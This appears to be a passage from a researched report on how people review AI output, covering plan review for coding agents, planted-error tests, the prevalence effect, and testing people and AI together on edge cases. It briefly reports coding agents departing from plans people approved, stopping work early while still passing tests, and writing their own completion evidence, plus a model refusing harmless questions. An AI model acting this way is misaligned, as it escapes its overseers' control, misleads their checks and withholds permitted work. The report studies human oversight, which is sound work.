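Developers can also review an agent's plan before it writes any code. A plan is shorter than the finished program, and correcting a misunderstanding at this stage takes little work. But Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners and found that they often read plans superficially. Six said they skimmed plans, limited their reading time or went straight past them. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they expected to check the code later or could reverse the change.

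One of the ten spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the code line by line. Another barely reviewed the finished code because they had "already [seen] it" in the plan. Either approach can work alone, but if a team has both a plan review and a code review, each reviewer may count on the other to do the careful reading.

Felder and colleagues built a tool called Waypoint to direct reviewers' attention to the parts of a plan that matter most. It separates assumptions the agent has checked in the code from those it has only asserted, lists important decisions with the alternatives the agent rejected, and gives each stage a test or a question for a person to answer. Reviewers can comment on any passage or reject an assumption. The designers chose not to make reviewers confirm each item, to avoid another series of automatic clicks.

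In the main study, 16 developers each planned two new features for a bookmark manager, one with Waypoint and one with the ordinary planning mode of Claude Code or Codex.

| | Ordinary planning | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for review and revision | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Separate requests, questions and comments | 54 | 83 |
| … asking for tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| … correcting or adding required behaviour | 7 | 15 |
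| … about the plan's presentation | 12 | 7 |
| Developers' requests the agent carried out, where these could be checked | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |

With Waypoint, the developers paid more attention to what the program should do and how to verify it. The times include the agent's revisions, so the developers did not spend all of the extra ten minutes reading. In seven of the 32 sessions, the developer made no comments or requests.

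Developers were also more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan unsupervised (3.88 out of 5, compared with 3.38), but they did no better on a short quiz about the program and the plan. A well-organised plan may raise people's confidence more than their understanding. The study included no deliberate errors, so it can't show whether Waypoint helps people find faulty plans or merely makes them more comfortable approving any plan.

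After the sessions, the researchers had the agents carry out all 32 plans. Every result passed the researchers' tests of the requested features, and so did 16 programs that agents wrote with no plan. On that measure, neither kind of plan review had any benefit. But the tests covered only part of the task. One program passed them all even though the agent stopped after the server code and omitted the planned web and mobile changes.

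The agents also departed from plans people had approved. One developer asked for a shared component so that the agent wouldn't have to change 83 places in the code. The agent created the component, connected it to one place, and edited the others individually across 34 files. Felder and colleagues cite a larger analysis of almost 17,000 agent runs in which departures from the plan were frequent. Approving a plan therefore covers only what the agent proposes to do, and someone still has to compare the finished code with the plan.

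Waypoint makes that comparison easier by having the agent record evidence that it met each requirement. The agents marked 161 requirements as complete in this way and left 49 for human judgment. But the agent writes these records itself, and Luu's video shows why a reviewer should rerun at least some of the checks. Nobody tested whether reviewers would do so, because the developers never saw the finished code.

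### Asking what would change the recommendation

Lumbroso proposes that every important choice come with the condition that would reverse it, which could help with both hidden judgment calls and long plans. In the farming trial, the agent might have written, "I recommend yield per hectare. If the board cares more about what farmers spend, use yield per unit of cost." The analyst would then have known that there was a decision to make and what it depended on.

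Lumbroso suggests recording five things for each choice: the options, the recommendation, the reasons, the agent's confidence, and what would change the recommendation. Under a related convention, an agent that reports a task as finished must also list what it did not verify. An agent can fill in all of this with plausible text, so Lumbroso also proposes a test.

In one of Lumbroso's examples, an agent is asked how a mobile app should keep its users logged in. It recommends one method but writes that it would switch to another if a security review required the company to be able to cut off access immediately. Someone who has seen only this record predicts what the agent would choose if the brief included that requirement, and if only the app's colour scheme changed. The same model then receives the original brief and each altered brief, without the record.

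If the agent switches methods for the security requirement but not for the colours, the record correctly predicted its behaviour. If the security requirement makes no difference, the agent may have invented the stated condition, or it may have found a way to meet the requirement with the original method. If the colours make a difference, something missing from the record may be influencing the choice, or the agent's answers may vary from run to run. Repeating each run helps separate these explanations. Lumbroso recommends testing a sample of decisions because testing all of them would be expensive.

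The test checks whether a record predicts what the agent does, not whether its recommendation is good. Lumbroso leaves open how well such predictions would work in practice, and the trial of analysts did not test whether stated conditions would reduce deference. Some analysts would probably accept a stated condition as readily as they accepted the recommendation.

The test could also miss the kind of influence the trial created. The agent favoured yield per hectare because of a coin flip and a hidden instruction, but it could still have truthfully stated a condition under which the other measure would be better. If the board then said it cared about costs, the agent might well have switched, and the record would have passed. Lumbroso's test keeps the model and its settings the same, so the hidden instruction would be present in every run. To discover it, someone would have to give the original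 brief to an agent without that instruction and see whether the recommendation changed.

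## What do planted errors show about review at work?

Nearly all the experiments so far took place outside people's ordinary work, and the participants knew they were in a study. An organisation can test review on a normal working day by putting known mistakes, called *planted errors*, into the usual queue without telling reviewers which items they are. It can then count how many the reviewers catch.

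### Fake cheating alerts in an online exam

People take the Duolingo English Test at home, and universities use the results in admissions. An AI model analyses each test-taker's keystrokes for signs of copy-typing (transcribing text from another source instead of composing it). When the model raises an alert, a trained proctor watches the recording and accepts or rejects the alert. Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), in *When Machines Mislead*, tested whether Duolingo's proctors would reject false alerts.

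They took 170 past sessions in which the model had raised no copy-typing alert and proctors had found no misconduct, attached a fake alert to each, and mixed them into the proctors' real work. The proctors didn't know that any alerts were fake. The test takers already had their certified results, so a wrong decision could not hurt them. Over two weeks in early 2025, proctors rejected only half of the fake alerts.

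Duolingo then revised its guidelines. The old version listed irregular typing, unusual body movements and irregular eye movements as signs for proctors to look for. The new one dropped irregular typing, which the AI had already analysed, and added the presence of an external resource. Duolingo also instructed proctors to uphold an alert only if they saw suspicious behaviour in the video. In July 2025, the researchers repeated the test with 170 different sessions.

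| Share of alerts that proctors rejected | Original guidelines | Revised guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Fake alerts | 50% | 71% |
| … for Western test takers (American, Canadian, French) | 68% | 87% |
| … for Chinese test takers | 18% | 71% |
| … for Indian test takers | 40% | 58% |
| Genuine alerts | 9% | 13% |

A "genuine" alert is one the model really raised, whether or not the person cheated, so some of those rejections may have been correct. If all the genuine alerts were right, proctors' ability to tell correct alerts from incorrect ones (d′) rose from about 1.3 to 1.7, which would mean that they had not simply become more willing to reject alerts.

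The new guidelines may still let more cheats through. If ten alerts in 100 are false and proctors treat them like the fake ones, the change would mean that about two fewer innocent people have an alert upheld and about four more cheats escape. A testing company might well accept that, since a false accusation can lose someone a university place, but the figures for fake alerts alone would not have shown the trade-off.

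The rate also varied widely by nationality. Under the original guidelines, proctors upheld 82% of the fake alerts against Chinese test takers and 32% of those against Western ones. In the second study, this gap was no longer statistically significant, but the gap between Indian and Western test takers was. Each group had only 15 to 30 test takers per study, so the percentages are imprecise. Belzak and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between proctors and test takers may contribute to these differences, since 70% of the proctors came from the Americas or Europe.

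They also warn against crediting the guidelines with the whole improvement. The two studies used different sessions, about five months apart, so something else may have changed. Randomly assigning proctors to the old or new guidelines during the same weeks would have given a clearer answer.

The fake alerts may also have been unusually easy to reject, because the researchers attached them to sessions that the model had rated very unlikely to involve copy-typing. The model's own false alarms come from people whose typing looks suspicious.

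Duolingo's usual quality checks had not exposed the problem. *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval* (Ortmann Lee, 2026), a conference talk about the experiment, reports that reviewers consistently scored above 90% on the company's accuracy measures, yet accepted half of the fake alerts. Duolingo changed only the instructions between the two studies, not the AI model or the interface.

### Fictional weapons in airport X-rays

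Airports have used planted errors for at least twenty years. *Threat image projection* adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. When a security officer reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was fictional. If it was, the officer examines the bag again without the added image. The system records each hit and miss, and the European Union requires extra training for officers whose hit rate falls below a threshold. Like people who review AI output, the officers have to find rare problems in a long stream of mostly harmless items.

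In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these events from 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to take real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers who found more fictional threats also found more real items. An officer whose hit rate was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test.

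But hit rates were higher for fictional threats than for real items, so an officer who finds 90% of the fictional threats will probably find fewer than 90% of real ones. The scores are better for comparing officers or tracking changes over time than for estimating how many real weapons get through.

Some fictional threats are easier to find because they look artificial. A bomb may appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that about one image in six had such a flaw. The effect was small. They estimated that without the badly aligned threats, officers would have missed 12.8% of the fictional threats instead of 11.7%. An organisation that plants errors in AI-written text could have a bigger problem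 if, for example, a colleague writes them in a style noticeably different from the AI's.

Planted errors can also become too familiar. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the average hit rate rose over the four years, which made it harder to tell good officers from very good ones. The officers may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the planted images. The researchers recommend replacing more of the images, especially the easy ones, once the average hit rate approaches 90%.

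### Why people miss rare errors more often

Airports also plant threats because real ones are rare. People miss a larger share of targets when targets seldom appear, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe demonstrated this effect in a hospital. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists. Even with the planted cases, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers.

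Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic were found by all six. They also knew the laboratory session was a study, so the rarity of cancer in the clinic may not explain the whole difference.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. The researchers found no significant difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and security officers. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average effect may be exaggerated.

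As an AI improves, reviewers may catch a smaller share of its remaining errors. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* describes an experiment in which people reviewed boxes that a simulated AI had drawn around letters in a picture. The more accurate the AI was, the more often people accepted a box around the wrong letter.

The prevalence effect also limits how far laboratory results apply to review at work. In many of the experiments on explanations and interfaces, the AI was wrong in a sixth to a half of the cases. Reviewers whose AI is wrong once in a hundred cases may catch a smaller share of its errors than the participants did.

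### How many errors to plant

Planting errors makes errors more common, which can change the behaviour the organisation wants to measure. Suppose reviewers handle 2,000 AI outputs a month and 20 of them (1%) are wrong. Planting another 20 doubles the number of errors. Planting 100 would make nearly 6% of the outputs wrong, and reviewers might become more alert than usual. But at 20 a month, it takes five months to plant 100.

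Some organisations may want to use planted errors to make reviewers more alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T that appeared in only 10% of the displays. They found it more often when the researchers mixed in extra displays that all contained a T, and pointed it out after each answer. When students had to look for both T and O, but the extra displays contained only one of these letters, they improved only at finding that letter.

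Finding a letter is much simpler than checking a contract or a diagnosis. Still, the result suggests that planting only wrong doses might not help a doctor notice that an allergy has been left out.

Other evidence is less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier experiment in which bursts of frequent targets helped people find rare ones but also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

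Feedback can help or hurt, depending on what reviewers learn from it. Caruso and colleagues found that the prevalence effect was larger when people were told after every case whether they had been right. This is probably because nearly all of the feedback confirmed that nothing was there. Feedback given only on planted errors reminds people that errors do occur.

An organisation that wants to measure its ordinary review should therefore plant few errors and withhold the results until the test ends. If it wants to keep reviewers alert, it can plant more errors and give reviewers the results straight away. The catch rate then measures how well they review when errors are being planted, and it may fall if the planting stops.

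### Designing a test

Take the hospital that uses AI to draft summaries of patients' stays. It could choose errors that differ in how serious they are and how hard they are to notice:

| | Easy to notice | Hard to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | A dose 100 times too high | A missing allergy |
| Minor | A misspelt ward name | A routine test dated one day late |

The hospital should report the catch rate for each group separately, because the choice of errors strongly affects the overall rate. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos on a five-point scale, after the researchers had deliberately changed some of the ratings. The experts caught 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. They caught 44% overall and objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

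Somebody also has to check that each planted error is really an error. Dong and colleagues changed 34 ratings but discarded eight, because the experts did not clearly agree on the right rating or because finding the error required knowledge from outside the video. If they had kept those eight, they might have marked experts down for reasonable judgments.

The AI's past mistakes are a good source of realistic errors to plant. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends that companies record how severe each defect in AI-generated work was and whether they found it during review, after review or once the work was in use. Defects found only after approval are especially useful because they have already got past a reviewer.

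The test also needs correct outputs, to measure false alarms. Evans and colleagues planted as many healthy mammograms as cancers, whereas the airport system recorded no usable false-alarm rate. The hospital could include summaries that a second doctor has checked against the record and found correct.

Planted errors must not reach anyone who might act on them. Evans and colleagues gave their cases fictitious names and numbers and kept them out of the official reports. If a radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report on a case, the researchers revealed that it was a test. The hospital could likewise use invented patients and have its software stop every planted summary after the doctor's decision. It should test this with harmless changes first, and someone should check each day that no planted summary has got through.

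Staff should know that the hospital plants errors, but not which ones. All 14 radiologists in the mammogram study gave written consent, and the airport officers knew about the monitoring. Duolingo's proctors did not know about the fake alerts, which made the test more realistic but could damage trust if they found out later. Announcing the programme may make people more careful for a while, so the hospital might ignore the first weeks of results. It should also count the time doctors spend on planted summaries as part of their workload.

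### What a given number of planted errors can establish

If reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted errors, the best estimate of their catch rate is 70%, but chance affects the result. An approximate 95% confidence interval is

0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 100) = 0.70 ± 0.09

or about 61% to 79%. Planting 400 errors would halve the margin. To compare two versions of a screen, the hospital needs more still. With 100 errors on each and catch rates of 70% and 80%, the margin on the difference is about 12 percentage points, so the new screen might be no better. It would take about 290 errors per screen to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

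A perfect score also leaves some doubt. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives a formula for how often an AI might still make errors after people have checked *k* of its drafts and found nothing wrong. The same formula works for reviewers who have caught all of *k* planted errors. At 95% confidence, the highest miss rate that fits the result is

1 − 0.05^(1/*k*), or roughly 3/*k*

Reviewers who catch all 60 planted errors could still have a miss rate of nearly 5%. To show that they miss fewer than 1%, they would have to catch about 300 in a row.

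These calculations treat every judgment as independent. If ten reviewers each see the same ten errors, the hospital gets 100 judgments but learns about only ten errors, and the result depends heavily on which ten it chose.

Judging individual reviewers takes far more data. If the hospital divides 100 errors equally among ten doctors and one doctor catches seven, that doctor's long-run catch rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 89%. Buser and colleagues calculated how many fictional threats an officer has to see before differences between officers mostly reflect ability instead of luck. On average, about 125 were enough for a first indication. They recommend a stricter standard for decisions with consequences for an officer, such as compulsory retraining, and meeting it took an average of 214.

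The numbers would differ for doctors, but a doctor who saw two planted errors a month would take almost nine years to reach 214. Most organisations should therefore use planted errors to judge and improve the review process, not to discipline individuals.

### Errors that nobody thought to plant

A high catch rate applies only to errors like the planted ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. People may have different weaknesses from AI reviewers, but a test with only inserted mistakes would not have revealed this one. Litvak also notes that nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those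 in real papers.

The same uncertainty affects any estimate of how many real errors get through, because planted errors don't show how often reviewers catch real ones. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of the planted errors and, in the same period, find 14 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 20, and reviewers missed six. But if they catch only 35% of real errors, there were about 40, and they missed 26.

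To find out, the organisation also needs a second reviewer to independently re-check a random sample of approved outputs. This can reveal unexpected kinds of error, which the organisation can then plant in the next test, though the second reviewer may miss the same errors as the first.

Errors planted in the review queue also can't test what happens before an output reaches the queue. To test automatic approvals like Cigna's, an insurer would have to submit test claims at the start of the process, much as airports send people carrying real prohibited items through the whole checkpoint.

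## What happens when the AI meets cases it cannot handle?

Planted errors test reviewers while the AI is working about as well as usual, but an AI can also get much worse. A hospital might buy a scanner whose images differ from those the AI learned from, or start treating patients whom the training data left out. An *edge case* is an unusual input on which the AI is less reliable than it is on average. A run of edge cases or a technical fault can make a normally reliable AI perform badly without any change on the reviewer's screen.

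*Graceful degradation* means that the joint performance of the human and AI declines gradually and visibly as cases get harder or the AI gets worse. Suppose doctors alone read 80% of scans correctly, and their AI's accuracy drops from 95% to 60%. The decline is graceful if the doctors realise something is wrong and overrule the AI often enough to stay near 80%, but not if they keep following it and end up at 65% without anyone noticing. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* calls the opposite brittleness, in which performance collapses in critical situations.

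When an AI shows "image quality too low", the doctor knows to read the scan without the AI. If it fails silently, its wrong answers look the same as its right ones, and the doctor can find the problem only by examining the case.

### Doctors and a failing heart-sound AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, simulated a silent failure. Their 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced doctors. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The instructions said that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had edited its recommendations so that they were right on nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten.

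Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they listened. The other half gave their own answer before seeing it and could then revise. This kind of cognitive forcing had reduced overreliance in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues.

With the AI, participants were right 81% of the time in the first block of ten and 58% in the last. The forcing group's first answers, given without the AI, serve as a baseline, and their accuracy did not change significantly. In each of the last three blocks, accuracy with the AI was below that baseline. The participants could still do the task, but the bad advice led them to wrong answers.

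Forcing did not help. In the last block, where every right answer meant overruling the AI, the forcing group was right 52% of the time and the other group 65%. Many people must have given up correct answers they had just recorded. The reported spread of scores implies a margin of error of about 14 percentage points on this 13-point difference, so the result is weak evidence that forcing does harm.

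Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned on their own that the system had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed it. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. The forcing group also became less confident in their first answers, although these were about as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to question their own judgment instead of the AI's.

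The decline may also have been hard to see. If a doctor is right in a share *a* of cases, the AI is right in a share *r*, and their errors are unrelated, they disagree in

*a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

of cases. A doctor who is right 80% of the time would disagree with a 90% accurate AI in 26% of cases and with a 60% accurate AI in 44%. Over ten cases, that is about three disagreements instead of four, or the reverse, and the doctor doesn't know who was wrong in any of them.

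The experiment has several limits. The blocks always came in the same order, which may have affected the results. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra sign of malfunction, so they cannot separate the effect of the mismatch from that of the wrong advice. Nearly half of the participants had no professional experience, although experience made no difference to the results. Real malfunctions are also usually subtler than an AI that is always wrong.

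A chess experiment controlled better for order. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed data on 100 people who made 30 decisions each. After the twentieth decision, the AI's accuracy fell from 80% to 20% for one group and rose from 20% to 80% for the other. The first group chose good moves 70% of the time before the change, 21% over the next five decisions and 33% over the last five. The moves they chose before seeing the advice showed no comparable drop.

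Liu summarises such results as the share of earlier performance that people keep. In this experiment, the share was 0.208 / 0.696 = 30% in the first five decisions after the change and 0.328 / 0.696 = 47% in the last five, an average of 38.5%. Measuring both periods helps distinguish a brief drop from a lasting one. The chess players were adapting, but most were still far below their earlier level when the experiment ended.

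People do not always follow an AI's mistakes. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can give when the defendant does not respond. People using the AI generally did better than people or the AI alone, and they caught most of its mistakes. But the AI was more accurate than unassisted people on every requirement. The study shows that people can catch a good AI's occasional errors, but it does not show whether they can cope when the AI breaks down.

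### Joint Activity Testing

Engineers at Ohio State University have developed Joint Activity Testing, a way to test an AI and its users together before the AI goes into use. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) describe their method as measuring people's performance across increasingly challenging cases in which the AI does well, moderately or badly. Testers report these results separately, so they can see where performance starts to fall and how steeply.

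The largest test so far involved 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient. They always saw the patient's vital signs and lab results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's estimate of the percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, annotations that marked relevant data, both, or neither. Participants performed well if they reported high concern for emergency patients and low concern for the others.

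Morey and colleagues report that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages compare scores based on the concern ratings, so they don't mean nurses misjudged twice as many patients. The annotations made little difference when the prediction was also on the screen. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo says the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away".

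The AI struggled with some cases that nurses easily judged correctly alone, but the nurses also got those cases wrong when they came with a misleading prediction. An organisation that tested the nurses and the AI separately would have expected the nurses to correct the AI's mistakes in these cases.

An average could also hide the effect of the worst predictions. If nine predictions in ten were as good as the best ones and one in ten as bad as the worst, participants would still do roughly 43% better on average than without AI.

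The experiment used realistic software, but most participants were undergraduates and there were only ten cases. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review of approaches to designing such systems, calls the group's work promising but "not yet definitive". Morey and colleagues acknowledge that the method is slower and more expensive than automatic tests of the AI alone, and that planning it takes expertise.

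### How an average hides unreliable cases

A table in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) gives results for 15 cases that people classified as cancer or benign. On average, people were right 53% of the time alone and 67% with the AI, but their accuracy fell in all three cases that the AI got wrong. One of these was a cancer, which 86% of people recognised without the AI and 46% recognised with it. In the other two, accuracy fell from 74% to 32% and from 12% to 4%.

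The AI's own average accuracy can mislead in the same way. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. But on average, they answered all four variants correctly four times each in only 86% of the groups.

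Small differences between models on a single try can become large when the models have to be consistent. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 91.2%. On the stricter measure, which requires consistency, Astra scored 92.4% and Opus 63.0%. Part of the difference came from Opus refusing to answer some harmless questions.

Astra's errors were concentrated on a few questions, which it almost always got wrong. If they had been spread evenly over all the questions, it would have got 16 answers in a row right only 0.978¹⁶ = 70% of the time, and it did much better than that. A reviewer who asked Astra one of these questions again would therefore usually get the same wrong answer, with no inconsistency to raise suspicion. Weaker models were less consistent, so asking them again would reveal more of their errors.

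Reviewers also cannot rely on their own sense of which questions are hard. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the tasks the models did worst on, though people found them easy. People should therefore be able to catch many of these errors, but only if they look at the image instead of judging whether the answer sounds reasonable.

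People may not treat a surprising failure, such as an error on an easy task, as a special warning either. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults an AI that made errors on either the easiest or the hardest of ten diagrams. Participants then bid to use the AI on a task that paid 50 cents if it succeeded. They bid less after seeing more errors, 27 cents after one and 21 cents after five, but errors on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones.

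Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had failed, so the error rates they report do not apply to ordinary work. Their results are more useful as evidence that an AI with a high average score can be consistently wrong about particular cases.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Some edge cases come from groups that the training data left out. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, simulated this by training simple models on only part of their data. They trained two models to predict whether defendants would break the terms of their release or reoffend, using only people aged at least 25 or 26, and then tested the models on younger defendants too. They trained a third model to identify professions from longer biographies and tested it on short ones too. Each task had 1,296 online participants.

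| Accuracy alone | People, familiar inputs | AI, familiar inputs | People, unfamiliar inputs | AI, unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On familiar inputs, people with AI help did worse than the AI alone in all three tasks. The gap was smaller on unfamiliar inputs, in large part because the AI did worse on them, but people with AI help still did not significantly outperform the AI alone.

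On release terms, people agreed with the AI's wrong predictions less often for younger defendants than for older ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may be better at spotting the AI's mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. But people who never saw a prediction also matched the wrong ones less often for younger defendants, so the difference doesn't show that anyone noticed the AI failing. The study used lay people and much simpler models than today's. Its lasting contribution is its design, which reports results on familiar and unfamiliar inputs separately.

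### How to test people and the AI together

An organisation can build a test from edge cases of its own. They can come from three places:

- Incidents. Past errors and complaints are evidence of where the AI has actually failed.
- Rare subgroups. The organisation can compare the AI's accuracy by age, site, type of equipment or length of document, and take cases from the groups where it is lowest.
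- Altered inputs. Someone can take a case that the AI handles well and change a detail that matters.

Kelly and colleagues found that models sometimes give the textbook answer to a familiar riddle even when someone has changed its key condition. A hospital could test for this by writing up a typical case of pneumonia but including one result that rules pneumonia out. The hospital should write several variants, because 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant of one spatial question but mostly answered the other three correctly.

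As with planted errors, experts have to confirm that each case has a clear right answer. Kelly and colleagues had four people answer each original question and dropped 64 of 315 groups because fewer than three got it right. They dropped another 115 after a quality check found problems such as ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers.

The test could then run as follows:

1. Run the AI on each case several times and sort the cases into groups by how often it is right. Keep plenty of ordinary cases in the mix.
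2. Have one set of reviewers judge the cases alone and a comparable set judge them with the AI. Keep the case groups about equally hard for people where possible, and vary the order.
3. For each group, plot the accuracy of people alone, the AI alone and both together against how reliable the AI is.
4. Compare the results with Schlicker and colleagues' two criteria. Under the first, review succeeds if people with the AI do better than the AI alone. Under the second, it succeeds if they do no worse than people without it.
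5. Ask reviewers whether the AI changed and which cases they would have referred to someone else.

The unassisted results must come from the same cases as the assisted ones. In one trip-planning experiment that Liu (2026) reanalysed, people were worse at complex plans even before they saw any advice. They also seemed to cope worse with wrong advice on those plans, but adjusting for their earlier results removed most of the difference.

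Mixing the order of cases works for comparing different kinds of case, but it can't show whether people notice an AI getting worse over time. To test that, the organisation could give some reviewers an AI that gets worse halfway through and others one that stays the same. The second group would show how much tiredness or practice changes the results.

### A worked example

Suppose a hospital runs this test on an AI that reads scans. All the numbers are invented.

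| Kind of case | AI alone | People alone | Together | Better than the AI? | No worse than people alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 80% | 93% | No | Yes |
| Poor image quality | 80% | 78% | 84% | Yes | Yes |
| Rare subgroup | 60% | 76% | 70% | Yes | No |
| Altered scans | 20% | 75% | 50% | Yes | No |

Only the scans with poor image quality meet both criteria, which together require people using the AI to do at least as well as the AI alone or unassisted people, whichever is better. Each criterion can be easy to meet by itself. Almost anyone can do better than an AI that is usually wrong, and people using an excellent AI need little skill to do no worse than unassisted people. Schlicker and colleagues' participants never met both criteria. They did worse than the AI in the first block and worse than their unassisted baseline in the other three.

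The bottom two rows show brittle performance. People make up for some of the AI's errors but would do better without it. If the four kinds of case make up 90%, 6%, 3% and 1% of the hospital's work, overall accuracy is 91% with the AI and 80% without it, so the averages would give the hospital no reason to look further.

Out of 10,000 patients, doctors with the AI make about 1,200 fewer errors on the first two kinds of case than they would alone, and 43 more on the last two. The AI therefore reduces total harm unless the errors it adds are more than about 28 times as harmful as the ones it prevents. The hospital could avoid 18 of the 43 extra errors by switching the AI off for the rare subgroup, which it can identify in advance. But it may not be able to recognise inputs like the altered scans, because nothing marks them as different.

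The hospital should keep reporting all four rows when it tries to improve the results. In an art-judgment experiment that Liu (2026) reanalysed, people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right. A new screen could improve the bottom row simply by making doctors ignore the AI, but the results in the top row would then get worse.

### Letting the AI abstain or defer

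If an AI could tell which cases it can't handle, it could reveal failures that would otherwise go unnoticed. It could do this by giving no answer (*abstention*) or by passing the case to someone else, usually a person (*deferral*). *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) explains that deferral methods usually include an estimate of how well that person will do, while after abstention a simpler automatic rule may take over.

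The main difficulty is recognising which cases the AI cannot handle. In the experiment with clinicians described earlier, the researchers knew which predictions to withhold, but a real AI has to rely on something like its own confidence. In the 15 cancer cases, the AI was 94% confident in the answer that missed the cancer. A confidence threshold high enough to withhold that answer would have withheld 11 of the 15, including eight that were right.

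If people then did as well on those 11 cases as they had alone, overall accuracy would fall from 67% to 63%, but 86% of people would recognise the missed cancer instead of 46%. A hospital might well choose that, though it would lose the AI's help with most cases.

Current language models seldom abstain when they should. Models declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of the failed cases that Kelly and colleagues analysed. Claude models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their failed cases, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. The researchers did not count how often the models did this when their answers were correct, so a doubtful tone may not be a useful warning.

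An AI's uncertainty estimates may also be least reliable where the organisation needs them most. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Safety Gating for Vision–Language–Action Manipulation Under Domain Shift*, a study of robots, warns that these estimates may be less reliable in situations that the training or calibration data missed, and that operators may rely too heavily on the safeguard based on them. Reviewers who know that the AI refers doubtful cases to them could check the rest less carefully, including those where it is confident but wrong.

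Deferring a case to a person works only if the person can handle it better than the AI. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists imperfect experts, error rates that differ between subgroups and unclear accountability among the risks. A reviewer's reliability can also change during a shift, so a system that assumes fixed accuracy may send hard cases to an exhausted reviewer.

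In some cases, neither the person nor the AI should decide alone. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) shows this with an artificial task in which the AI sees one piece of information and the person sees another. Even a system that always picks the better of their two answers is limited, because some cases require both pieces. If the AI has the scan and the doctor has the patient's history, the doctor may need the AI to pass on its findings along with the case.

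A rule based on test results avoids some of these problems. If the AI does badly on a particular scanner or age group, the hospital can automatically route those cases to a doctor, however confident the AI is. The rule covers only failures that someone has already found.

### Monitoring across the organisation

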